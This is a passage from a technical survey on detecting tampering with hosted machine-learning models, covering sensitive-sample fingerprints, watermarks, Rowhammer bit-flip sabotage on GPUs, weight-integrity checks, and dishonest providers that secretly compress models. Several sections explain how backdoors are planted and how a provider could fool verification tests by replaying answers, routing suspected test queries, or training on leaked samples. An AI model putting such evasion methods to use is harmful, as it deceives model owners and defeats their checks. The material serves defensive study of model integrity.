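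In one experiment that comes close to this condition, He and colleagues added random noise to some of the weights in a single-layer classifier that recognised 40 faces. When the noise affected 1% of the weights, they detected more than 95% of the alterations.

$S$ does not depend on the direction of an attacker's change. In the toy model at $x = 4$, where $S$ is 20, raising $a$ by 0.01 and $b$ by 0.005 moves the output from 2 to 2.0402. Raising $a$ by 0.01 and lowering $b$ by 0.005 is a change of the same size, but it moves the output only to 1.9998. In a model this small, the second change is nearly harmless for every input. In a large network, the weights can shift so that the answers for the test pictures stay the same while the answers for other pictures change.

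An attacker who knows the samples can change the model while keeping its outputs on them exactly the same. The last layer of VGG-Face computes a score for each of 2,622 people by multiplying 4,096 neuron values by 4,096 weights and adding the results. Keeping Buckley's score fixed on three known samples imposes three conditions on the weights behind it, which leaves 4,093 independent directions in which to change them. The attacker can look among these for one that changes the score when the glasses are present. Each added sample removes at most one direction, so it would take about 4,100 samples, with outputs to full precision, to remove them all.

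The owner protects against this attack by keeping the samples secret. Anyone can know the method, but each owner starts from different photographs and so gets different samples. He et al. tested an attacker who generates other sensitive samples from the original model and retrains the altered model on them, hoping to make the owner's samples insensitive too. On sabotaged traffic-sign classifiers, this made detection easier because the extra training moved the weights further from the original. The experiment assumed that the attacker's samples differed from the owner's, so it did not measure the risk of reusing the same few pictures, which the provider could have stored during an earlier check.

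The restriction to the last layer is another assumption, which He et al. justify by noting that all the attacks known to them changed that layer. An attacker who flips a few bits in an earlier layer would violate this assumption. A picture whose top two labels are nearly tied may still change its label, since the flipped bits alter the values that reach the last layer, but the owner has not optimised the picture to detect changes in earlier layers.

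In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested the method much more broadly. They took image classifiers of three designs, trained on three collections of images, and altered them in six ways to produce 270 altered models. They measured how often the top label for a single input changed. On average, it changed 13.0% of the time for sensitive samples, compared with 7.1% for ordinary images.

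Sensitive samples did poorly on some of the alterations included in that average. When at most five bits were flipped, sensitive samples changed their label in 0.03% of cases and ordinary images in 2.33%. At those rates, an owner would need roughly 10,000 sensitive samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference, but only about 130 ordinary images. Ordinary images were also slightly better at detecting two forms of compression, which fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that sensitive samples are much worse at detecting compression than attacks.

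More surprisingly, ordinary images did better than sensitive samples after light fine-tuning of the last layer (0.24% against 0.01%), even though He and colleagues designed their samples for that layer. This may be partly because Hoque and colleagues adapted the published code, which they describe as maximising the gradient of a statistic based on log probabilities for a fixed set of classes. Maximising that gradient need not favour near-ties as $S$ does. They also measured samples one at a time, so choosing them to cover different neurons could not help. Still, their results are a good reason not to expect 94% from a single sample on another model.

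No method of this kind is likely to detect every attack. *TamperNN* (2019) describes the ideal as a single input whose classification changes under every possible attack, but says finding one is very unlikely. The practical goal is a small set of inputs with a high chance that an attack will change the classification of at least one.

### False alarms and authorised updates

He and colleagues claim that their method guarantees zero false alarms, because an unchanged model always gives the same output for the same input. Docena, Wahl and colleagues dispute this in *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021). Computers round the results of arithmetic, and how they round depends on the processor, the compiler and other software. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on the owner's machine and on the provider's.

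Docena and colleagues solve this by ignoring differences below a threshold, which they set at one percentage point of probability. They tested this on a small network that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which they treated as an innocent difference, changed the output for their first sample by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A backdoor changed it by 7.4 percentage points, so almost any threshold between the two would work. But the network had fewer than 7,000 weights, and rounding differences can build up over the many layers of a larger one.

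A threshold also requires probabilities. If a service returns only labels, the owner can see only whether a label changed. Sensitive samples are then more prone to false alarms than ordinary pictures, because a tiny rounding difference can change the label of a picture whose two leading probabilities are nearly equal. The owner can discard such samples, but this makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The outputs of hosted language models vary far more from run to run, so these models need a different kind of test.

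Since an authorised update also causes a mismatch, He and colleagues have the owner make a new fingerprint after each one. Generating a pool of 500 samples takes about 27 minutes, at 3.2 seconds per sample. That is fast enough, but if one team in a company updates the model and another checks it, they need to coordinate.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient ascent climbs from its starting picture to the nearest peak of $S$, so it can miss a much higher peak elsewhere. Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019) address this with Bayesian Compromise Detection, which searches more widely.

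Searching every possible image is impractical when each has thousands of pixels, so the method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild a similar image from the list. It then searches over these lists using Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few points, fits a statistical model that predicts how good every other point would be and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses those predictions to pick the next point. Because it also tries uncertain regions whose predicted value is modest, the search is less likely to stop at the first peak. Another advantage is that rebuilt images tend to resemble the training images.

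The price is computing time. In their survey, Gao and colleagues expect the method to become much slower on models with very many weights.

*Neural-BO* (2023) tested a gradient-free search for sensitive samples on handwritten digits. The images were shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 7 by 7, so the search covered only 49 numbers. The resulting samples were then enlarged to the original size and tried on 1,000 altered models. Eight samples detected nearly 90% of them, a better result than the other gradient-free searches in the comparison achieved. He et al. needed fewer samples, but they tested a different network, VGG-Face, against a different attack, so the figures don't show which search is better.

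Docena and colleagues also avoid gradients. They describe the network to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of mathematical conditions or proves that none exist. The owner asks the solver for a picture that is close to a given photograph and for which a particular kind of tampering would change the network's output by at least a chosen amount. For a backdoor, the researchers assumed that 30% of the weights into the output layer had grown by 0.05 to 0.25 and that the rest had stayed the same or shrunk. The request thus includes the direction of the change, which $S$ leaves out. But if the owner guesses the wrong kind of attack, the sample may be useless.

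The method is also far too slow for a modern network. Every ReLU can be on or off, so each one doubles the number of cases the solver may have to check. Docena and colleagues recorded which state each neuron was usually in and had the solver try the most likely combinations first. This let them handle several networks on which the plain method had run out of resources, but a network with hidden layers of 90, 60 and 30 neurons was still too large.

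### Fragile watermarks

The survey by Gao and colleagues classifies sensitive samples as fragile watermarks, using the term broadly for any mark that breaks when someone alters the model. More narrowly, a watermark is something the owner puts into the model, whereas sensitive samples leave the model unchanged. The survey sorts these methods by whether the owner needs the model's weights to create the mark and whether checking it also requires them. Sensitive samples require the weights only for creation.

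Some watermarks require access to the weights both to embed the mark and to check it. In 2020, Guan and colleagues computed a hash of a model and used a reversible technique from image processing to hide it in the weights that matter least to the model's performance. In 2021, Botta and colleagues divided the weights into blocks and marked each block, so that a check also shows where the change is. Such watermarks would be useful to an owner who can read the served file, for instance after a break-in at an honest host. They fail against a dishonest provider for the same reason a file hash does.

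Zhu and colleagues (2020) embedded a mark that the owner can check from outside the model. They trained the model in two stages so that chosen test inputs lie close to the point where its answer changes. According to the survey, this extra training makes the protected model perform somewhat worse, a drawback that sensitive samples avoid.

Two years later, Yin and colleagues removed the need for the model's weights. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another judges them, to learn where a model's labels change from its answers alone. An agent who sells access to someone else's model could use this method. However, such networks are hard to train reliably.

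Yuan and colleagues (2024) designed a semi-fragile watermark to survive light operations such as pruning and break under malicious ones such as inserting a backdoor. This would give fewer needless alarms to an owner who has agreed to compression, but it could miss compression that a provider carries out in secret. Gao and colleagues add that it is hard to choose settings that separate harmless changes from harmful ones in every situation.

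### Samples placed between labels

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two labels tie for the highest score. Almost any change to the weights shifts this boundary slightly, which may change the label of an input close to it. He and colleagues find such inputs indirectly, through $S$, while many later researchers search for them directly.

Aramoon and colleagues (2021) combined the two ideas by using samples that lie near a boundary and also activate many neurons. Gao and colleagues (2024) placed samples in pairs, one on each side of a boundary, so that a shift of the boundary in either direction should change the model's answer to one of them.

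Bai, He and colleagues, in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for places where several boundaries meet. Their method, IBSF, starts from a normal image and increases

$$-\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{top } K} p_c \log p_c ,$$

where the sum runs over the $K$ most likely labels and $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. For three or more labels, this pushes their probabilities towards equality. The image can then tip in several directions instead of one, and the owner needs only the top label to see it.

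SDBF, published in 2025 by a group that again included Bai, also gives the leading labels equal scores, but makes those scores large. This is meant to create a steep boundary, where a small change to the weights shifts the balance between the labels more. In MiSentry, from 2024, the owner makes a collection of altered models and searches for images that they label differently from the original. This uses examples of real changes instead of assuming that changes have no preferred direction, but the owner has to guess in advance what an attacker might do.

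Hoque and colleagues included these methods in their test of 270 altered models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's top label for a single input changed. In the targeted attack, they retrained the model to misclassify one chosen image. The averages in the last row also include the two kinds of compression.

| Change to the model | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
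|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6.4 | 30.6 | 38.7 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Targeted attack | 0.9 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.3 | 0.03 | 10.0 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Light fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| Average of all six | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 49.4 |

The backdoors here changed the labels of 6.4% of ordinary images, compared with the 22% implied for the altered VGG-Face. This helps to explain why the original method did so much worse in this test. At the average rates in the table, and if samples change their labels independently, detecting a backdoor with 95% probability takes about 45 ordinary images, nine sensitive samples or two SDBF samples. Aiming directly at the boundary clearly works better when the service returns only labels. On the targeted attack, however, the original method was about as good as the best of the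 new ones, and even a single SDBF sample missed four out of five cases.

Two further methods from 2025, ESF and RESF, carry sensitive fingerprints over to language models.

Higher sensitivity can also help a dishonest provider doctor its replies to test queries. Hoque and colleagues prove that the more often test inputs change labels compared with ordinary inputs, the easier it is in principle to tell the two apart.

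## Sabotage of a hosted model by a competitor

A company may profit when a rival's model fails, because customers may switch to another product or the model's owner may be blamed for an accident the failure causes. The saboteur could be an outside firm that breaks into the host's storage or one that rents space on the same machine as the victim. It could also be the host, since several large cloud companies sell their own models as well as serving other people's. He et al. classify attackers by how they reach the model, not by whom they work for, so a competitor could fit any of their cases.

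A host that competes with its customer would be the most dangerous saboteur, because it sees the requests and can choose the inputs on which a failure would hurt the customer most. But it has a lot to lose, because few firms would trust it with a model again if it were caught.

Sabotage is in one way easier to detect than a backdoor, because it does harm only if the model fails on inputs that ordinary customers send. Those customers may complain, and the owner can then test the model on the same inputs. The saboteur therefore wants the failure to do its damage before the owner traces it to the model.

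### Why overall accuracy can miss a broken class

The crudest sabotage makes the model wrong about nearly everything. He and colleagues exclude this case because the owner can detect it by sending normal inputs and checking the answers. If an untampered model is right 80% of the time, the chance that it gets five random pictures in a row wrong is $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000.

A failure confined to one class is much harder to see in an average. Suppose that a traffic-sign classifier is right 95.6% of the time and that stop signs make up one image in 40. If a saboteur makes it misread 98.6% of stop signs, its overall accuracy falls by only about 2.4 percentage points. The accuracy measured on $n$ random images also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

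$$\sqrt{\frac{0.956 \times 0.044}{n}} ,$$

which is 2.1 points for 100 images. An owner who tests with 100 images could easily put the drop down to bad luck. It would take about 700 labelled images to make the drop three times as large as the chance variation.

Sending a picture of each type of sign, as described earlier, would catch this case. It could miss sabotage that affects only stop signs photographed at dusk, or only images from the camera that one important customer uses.

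### The stop-sign experiment

He et al. tested sabotage of a single class on a small seven-layer network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of more than 40 types of sign. The network identified 95.6% of signs correctly.

One sabotaged version was fine-tuned to misread stop signs as any other sign, and it misread 98.6% of them. Another was fine-tuned to read a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit, which it did 87.3% of the time. The second version is harder to produce and probably more dangerous, since a car that obeyed it would speed up at a junction.

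The table gives the percentage of trials in which the owner saw at least one difference from the reference model's answers.

| What the owner sent | What the service returned | Any wrong answer | Always "100 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sensitive sample | Top label | 87.7 | 97.9 |
| 1 sensitive sample | All probabilities to two decimals | 88.8 | 100 |
| 1 sensitive sample | Top three labels | 100 | 100 |
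| 2 sensitive samples | Top label | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| 3 sensitive samples | Top label | 99.99 | 100 |

Two sensitive samples detected the first version almost every time, while two ordinary images detected it in only 10.6% of trials. Choosing the sensitive samples to cover different neurons helped, since two picked at random from the same pool detected it in 92.9% of trials.

For the first version, the top three labels revealed the change every time, whereas a full list of probabilities to two decimals was hardly better than the top label alone. He et al. explain that most of the probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero. A ranking still shows which sign came second and third, even if both have probabilities below 0.5%. An owner who can choose the output format should therefore ask for several labels when the model is usually very confident.

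The result for ordinary images also shows that the sabotage was less confined than its design suggests. If two images detect a change 10.6% of the time, the altered network must give a different label on about

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.106} \approx 5.4\%$$

of ordinary images. Stop signs can account for only about 2.5 points of this if they make up one image in 40, so more than half of the changed answers were probably on other signs. Accuracy on those signs could still stay about the same, because some answers that had been right became wrong and others that had been wrong became right. The retraining of VGG-Face had similar side effects on ordinary faces.

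At that rate, an owner who compares answers one by one would need about 54 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. A single photograph of a stop sign would work better, but the owner would have to know to send one. Sensitive samples are therefore most useful when the owner doesn't know which inputs the saboteur chose. They would be less useful against a saboteur who could change one class while leaving the weights that produce the other answers almost untouched.

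### Flipping bits in a shared machine's memory

A saboteur who fine-tunes the model has to replace the file or the running copy. A competitor on the same machine might instead damage a few of the weights in memory without having permission to write to them. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in tightly packed rows. Accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in the rows beside it and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers call this effect Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computers for more than ten years.

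The harm from one flipped bit depends heavily on how the model stores its numbers. Many models use 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which a group of bits called the exponent sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms everything else the network computes. Flipping the lowest bit of the number turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, which has no visible effect.

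A flipped bit does less harm to an 8-bit weight because the weight cannot leave its fixed range. On a scale from −1 to 1, the worst flip moves it by about 1. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found that 100 random flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by less than one percentage point. They then used a search program to find the most damaging bits. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among the 1,000 possible labels. For the larger ResNet-50, 11 bits out of 204 million were enough.

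Rakin and colleagues simulated this experiment, so it shows which bits matter but not how easily an attacker could reach them. The search also requires the model's weights and a few hundred sample images, though not the training data. A competitor could download a public model's weights but would have to steal a private model's. Neither storing the weights with still fewer bits nor training the network to tolerate flipped bits gave consistent protection.

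The position of the flipped bits also matters. On a classifier with ten classes, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error near the input grows as it passes through later layers. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose early layers, which sensitive samples do not target. This may help explain why those samples performed so badly on flipped bits in tests by Hoque and colleagues. However, ordinary photographs are enough to detect an attack that has reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

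### From simulation to real graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In July 2025, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an Nvidia GPU. The GPU was an A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers flipped eight bits in the part of the memory they tested, and used four of those flips to attack image classifiers with 16-bit weights.

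Two of the four bits landed in the critical position in the exponent. Either one alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, and the accuracy of four other classifiers collapsed in the same way. The other two bits landed in less important positions and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Unlike the attack on 8-bit weights, this one did not require choosing the weight carefully. Lin and colleagues placed the model's weights at a different random position in memory on each attempt, and the average drop in accuracy exceeded 99% of the original accuracy within eight attempts.

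The attack needs several conditions to hold at once:

- The attacker and the victim share one GPU, taking turns on it, and keep their data in the same part of its memory.
- The attacker can run programs of their own on that GPU.
- The memory has a cell that flips in a harmful direction, and the victim's weights end up on top of it.
- Error-correcting code, or ECC, is off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data, so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit.

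The A6000 meets the last condition by default. It comes with ECC switched off because ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests. But Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other GPUs, including the A100, a common data-centre chip with a different type of memory. They also failed to damage models with 32-bit weights, since none of their eight flips fell on the bit that matters most in that format. Using Nvidia's option to divide a GPU's memory into separate partitions, or giving each customer a whole GPU, would also prevent the attack.

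The sabotage would also be crude. A model that falls to 0.1% accuracy will bring complaints within minutes, and restarting it loads a clean copy of the weights from the file. The owner might then blame a hardware fault. A brief failure could still drive away the victim's customers, especially if it recurred, but it is very different from a classifier that misreads one sign for months without anyone noticing. More selective damage is possible in principle. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors by flipping bits, though they did not attempt this on a GPU themselves.

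### Nvidia's response and a stronger attack

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about the flaw in January 2025. In July the company urged customers to switch on ECC and said the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Switching on ECC was sound advice against this attack, which could flip only single bits.

The advice soon proved inadequate. In August 2026, *GPUThor*, by Lin, Qu and colleagues, described a method that produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs with ECC off. Their first attack had produced 16. With so many flips, some fall in the same small block of data, where the ECC on these GPUs can repair only one. It can detect two but not repair them, and three can cause it to "correct" the data to a wrong value.

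On an A6000 with ECC enabled, the new attack caused an error that the hardware could not correct about once an hour. Each error stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. A competitor could interrupt a rival's service this way without altering any of its answers. Lin and colleagues also used the bit flips to gain full control of the host computer. They did not use the flips to degrade a model, but anyone with that much control could also sabotage a single class by replacing the weights with a fine-tuned version.

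The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* warns that a miscorrected error could leave a model with a wrong weight that nobody would ever find. This seems too pessimistic. ECC alone would not report the error, but a check on the weights in memory could find it. Such errors were also rare. The researchers found only two triple flips in all the memory they tested, compared with 387 double flips.

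Nvidia published new guidance the same month. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for research, the company now warns against relying on ECC alone and recommends combining it with other measures, including isolating the host's memory from the GPU, watching the error records and reviewing which customers share a GPU. A driver update does not fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the hardware. The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other.

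A model's owner may not be able to follow any of this advice. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four types of GPU from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn on ECC. An owner who rents a whole server can at least read its count of corrected errors, and a sudden rise may be a sign of an attack. Someone who only uploads a model and receives an endpoint normally has to leave this to the host.

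### Checking the weights while the model runs

A file hash taken at loading cannot detect any of these memory attacks. The server reads the file, computes the hash, finds that it matches and copies the weights into the GPU's memory. The attacker then changes the copy. The file on disk is still correct, so hashing it again later gives the same match even though the model is returning nonsense.

The host therefore has to check the weights in memory repeatedly. Hashing the whole copy each time would take a while for a large model and would reveal only that something had changed. It takes less computation to divide the weights into small blocks and keep a short check value for each. Suppose one block contains the 8-bit weights 12, −7, 30 and 5, and the check value is their sum, 40. If an attacker flips the highest bit of the last weight, 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −88. The server can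 detect that this block is damaged without checking the others.

In 2021, Li and colleagues designed a check of this general kind against the attack of Rakin, He and Fan. According to Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, it stores the check bits in a separate memory so that damage to the weights does not also damage the check bits. When a block fails the check, the server sets all its weights to zero, because a single badly wrong weight may ruin every answer, whereas a network can usually work without a few of its weights, as pruning shows. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists the need for extra hardware support and the slowing of the model as drawbacks.

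A careful attacker could defeat a simple sum. In the example, also flipping the highest bit of −7 turns it into 121, and 12, 121, 30 and −123 again add up to 40. The designer can make such cancellation harder by using a secret key to choose which weights to sum together.

Gao and colleagues use a secret key this way in their method, which stores the check bits inside the weights. They scramble the order of the weights, then give each one bits that check its own value and bits that check its neighbour's. A match between the two kinds of check shows which weight has changed, and the server can use the neighbour to repair it. They put the chance of missing a changed weight at about one in a million, and report good recovery when fewer than 20% of the weights have changed.

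Making room for the check bits reduces precision, however. It lowered the accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 73.9% to 58.3%, and Gao and colleagues had to adjust one more bit in each weight to raise it to 74.0%. The owner would also have to agree to this modification before uploading the model, and then use the marked version as the reference.

Checks of this kind work against a competitor who shares the machine, because the host is then on the owner's side. Like file hashes, they do little against a competitor that is the host, or against an intruder who has taken full control of the computer. In those cases the owner still has to test the model from outside, repeatedly, because a test can't detect a bit that flips after it has run.

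### Real incidents

Researchers staged all the attacks described above on models they controlled. Their work shows what a competitor could do to a served model, but it is not evidence that any competitor has done it. TechSpot reported in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw used in the first GPU attack. Real cases might be hard to recognise, since a firm whose model failed for an hour could easily blame a bad update and would have little reason to tell its customers.

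Two incidents at AI companies are fairly similar to this kind of sabotage, although neither involved a competitor. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected. Comparing a served model with a reference would not have helped, because the interference happened during training, before there was a finished model to use as the reference. The team would have needed to protect the training code and records instead.

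In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. The altered prompt instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and users noticed when Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations. The model's weights were unchanged, so a file hash or a run-time weight check would not have detected the tampering. Comparing Grok's answers with those of a trusted copy running under the approved instructions could have revealed it.

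## A cloud provider that serves a compressed copy and expects to be tested

A provider that secretly compresses a customer's model saves money only while the answers stay good enough that nobody complains, so it will compress the model as carefully as it can. It also runs the server that receives the owner's test inputs, so it sees each input and decides which answer to return.

### What the provider saves

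The customer pays an agreed price, while the provider pays for memory, processors and electricity, so the provider may be tempted to charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) gives the example of a firm that advertises an image classifier with hundreds of layers but runs a support vector machine, an older and much lighter classifier. The contract may not protect the customer much. The paper notes that Google's service agreement for hosted models covered uptime but not accuracy. SafetyNets, a 2017 protocol that makes the provider prove its answers mathematically, was an early response to this temptation.

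Compressing the customer's own model is safer for the provider than swapping in an unrelated one, because the answers stay much closer to the originals. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) reports the 49-fold compression of VGG-16 mentioned earlier, which shrank the file from 552 MB to 11.3 MB in three steps. The first step removed the connections with the smallest weights, leaving 7.5% of all connections, and retrained the rest. The second sorted the remaining weights of each layer into groups and gave every weight in a group the same value, so the file needed only a short group number for each weight and a list of the shared values. For example, 16 weights of 32 bits take up 512 bits, but sorted into four groups they need only 16 group numbers of 2 bits and four values of 32 bits, or 160 bits in all. The last step gave the most common numbers the shortest codes, which saved another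 20% to 30%.

The compressed layers also ran three to four times faster and used three to seven times less energy. Fetching one number from main memory takes about 700 times as much energy as adding two numbers, so a model that needs less memory is cheaper to run as well as to store.

He and colleagues cite this result as a 0.33% loss of accuracy, but the original figures show a small gain, with the error rate falling from 31.50% to 31.17%. *DeepSZ* (2019) describes a method that compressed the last three layers of VGG-16, which hold most of the weights, 116-fold and reduced accuracy from 68.05% to 67.80%. An owner who measured accuracy on fresh images would need about 310,000 of them, all correctly labelled, for that drop to be three times as large as the chance variation. If accuracy rises, an accuracy test gives the owner no reason for suspicion.

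Comparing answers one by one again works much better than measuring accuracy. When Hoque and colleagues rounded the weights of their classifiers to between 8 and 4 bits, the top label changed for 21.1% of ordinary images on average. Pruning 5% to 40% of the weights changed it for 11.6%.

A provider may also struggle to match the best published results. Han and colleagues retrained their network on its training images after pruning and again after grouping the weights. A provider with only the uploaded weights would have to find similar images, perhaps among its customers' requests, or use a cruder method.

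### Eight-bit weights on CIFAR-10

He and colleagues tested a fairly crude compression method. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and cut its weights from 32 bits to 8. This produced the 8-bit classifier mentioned earlier, which was a quarter of the original size, and lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%.

The table shows how often sensitive samples exposed the compressed copy when the service returned only the top label. The last column shows the rate expected if each sample independently had a 50.29% chance of exposing the copy.

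| Samples sent | Measured detection (%) | Expected from independent samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.29 | 50.29 |
| 2 | 84.68 | 75.3 |
| 3 | 95.23 | 87.7 |
| 5 | 99.14 | 97.0 |
| 10 | 99.96 | 99.9 |

If the two samples were independent, both would miss the copy in $0.4971^2$, or 24.7%, of trials. In fact, both missed it in 15.3%. When the first sample missed the copy, the second therefore detected it 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under independence.

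This is probably because He and colleagues chose the samples to cover different neurons. A second sample that activates neurons the first left at zero can reveal rounding errors the first missed. The advantage shrinks as samples are added because fewer uncovered neurons remain. The comparison is approximate, since some samples may be more sensitive than others.

One sample did much worse here than on the altered VGG-Face, where it succeeded 94.1% of the time. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so many of the errors probably cancel when the network adds up its neuron values, whereas retraining for a backdoor pushes the weights towards one goal. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness with pruned models and suggest another reason, which is that pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the network's activity, and sensitive samples rely on similar signals to reveal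 a change.

The output format again made a large difference. When the service returned the top three labels, a single sample exposed the copy every time. Returning the top label with its probability, rounded to two decimals, seemed to make detection worse than returning the label alone. Two samples exposed the copy in 69.9% of trials with the probability and 84.7% without it. He and colleagues explain that most of these probabilities rounded to 100%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an owner who receives both can ignore the probability and compare the labels. The researchers may have compared only the probabilities in this test, or used different samples.

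### Three ways to pass the test

These detection rates assume that the provider runs the same model for every request. A provider that expects a test can do better.

The provider could replay old answers. Suppose the owner sends ten sensitive samples on the first day and the same ten every month after that. The provider serves the original model at first and stores a hash of each picture with the answer. Later it returns the stored answer for any picture whose hash matches and uses the compressed copy for the rest. It doesn't need to know which pictures were tests, and it can delete the original model. The owner can prevent this by never sending the same picture twice.

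The provider could also keep the original model and use it only for requests that look like tests. If an ordinary request is sent to the original by mistake, the customer still gets the right answer and the provider loses only the savings on that request. A filter that flags 1% of ordinary requests still lets the provider save money on the other 99%. The filter has to be cheap to run, however. Running both models on every request and returning the original's answer whenever they disagree would cost more than serving only the original.

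Finally, the provider could train the compressed copy to give the right answers to test inputs. Wang and colleagues gave a simulated provider 1,000 leaked sensitive samples per class and trained a compressed model on them. The model then passed more than 80% of new sensitive samples, which made those samples about as useful as random photographs. In earlier work by He and colleagues, however, such training made the sabotaged traffic-sign classifiers easier to detect. Keeping the owner's samples secret may therefore not be enough, because other samples made by the same procedure share patterns that a model can learn.

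In an early proposal, Canim and colleagues hid the test inside ordinary pictures. The genuine model learns an extra class, "contains a hidden message". The customer uses a second network to conceal a message in some pictures and sends them mixed with normal ones. The genuine model should detect the messages, while a substitute should classify only the ordinary objects. This could expose a middleman who never calls the advertised model. It would be much less effective against a provider that holds the model, because the provider could use the model to find the messages. A compressed copy might also still recognise them.

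### How PublicCheck makes its samples

Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck to work against a dishonest provider that knows the method and examines every query. They wanted test samples that look natural, take little computation to make and are numerous enough that nobody has to reuse one.

The model's developer gives an independent server the licensed model and some encrypted training data. The server makes the samples, records the licensed model's answers to them, and supplies a few samples to each user who pays for a check. The user sends these samples to the provider and compares the provider's answers with the recorded ones.

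Like the Bayesian search described earlier, PublicCheck uses an autoencoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and back. The server trains the autoencoder once and then makes samples as follows:

1. It takes a reference photograph $x$ and computes its latent code $z$.
2. It adds a growing change $\Delta z$ to the code and rebuilds the image each time, until the licensed model gives the rebuilt image a different label. This gives $\mu$, the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
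3. It draws new changes at random from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ and rebuilds an image from each. Some of these images fall just inside the boundary and others just outside.
4. It discards images that look too different from natural photographs of the same class. About a quarter pass.
5. It picks one of the remaining images at random and stores it with the licensed model's label.

Changing the latent code alters features such as texture or colour across the whole image, whereas a sensitive sample carries a faint pattern of altered pixels. Wang and colleagues found that only 1% of sensitive samples passed a similar test of whether they looked natural. The latent-code method needs only the model's labels, not its weights, so the agent who sells access to someone else's model can use it. With the default settings, a sample took about two seconds for small images and nine for faces.

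The third-party server is also the scheme's main weakness. It holds the model, some of the training data and the correct answers, so a provider that broke into it or bribed the people who run it could pass every check. Users have to trust that the server's copy is the right one, and the developer has to send it every authorised update. An owner who has the weights could avoid these problems by making the samples locally. The server is mainly useful to agents and customers who have no reference model of their own.

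### The claim of 100% detection

Wang and colleagues tested PublicCheck on classifiers for handwritten digits, two collections of everyday objects and the sex of people in photographs. They pruned 15% to 24% of the weights in the models for which they give figures, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. PublicCheck detected 97% to 98.6% of the compressed models with two samples and all of them with five. On the pruned CIFAR-10 model, the detection rate with two samples was 98% for PublicCheck, about 84.4% for sensitive samples and less than 10% for random photographs. PublicCheck also detected three kinds of backdoor every time with five samples.

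The claim of 100% detection in fewer than ten queries covers less favourable conditions. Reaching 100% took seven samples when all the reference photographs came from one class, and nine when the server used much coarser random changes, which make samples faster to produce.

On the pruned CIFAR-10 model, a single sample succeeded 57% of the time. Two independent samples should succeed in $1 - 0.43^2$, or about 82%, of trials, but the reported figure is 98%, which is hard to explain. He and colleagues obtained a similar though smaller jump by choosing samples to cover different neurons, whereas PublicCheck picks its samples at random.

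Hoque and colleagues later tested PublicCheck on a wider range of models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which compression changed the top label for a single input. SDBF, the method that places samples on steep decision boundaries, did best.

| Compression | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to between 8 and 4 bits | 21.1 | 18.8 | 51.7 | 66.4 |
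| Pruning 5% to 40% of weights | 11.6 | 9.7 | 40.8 | 62.0 |

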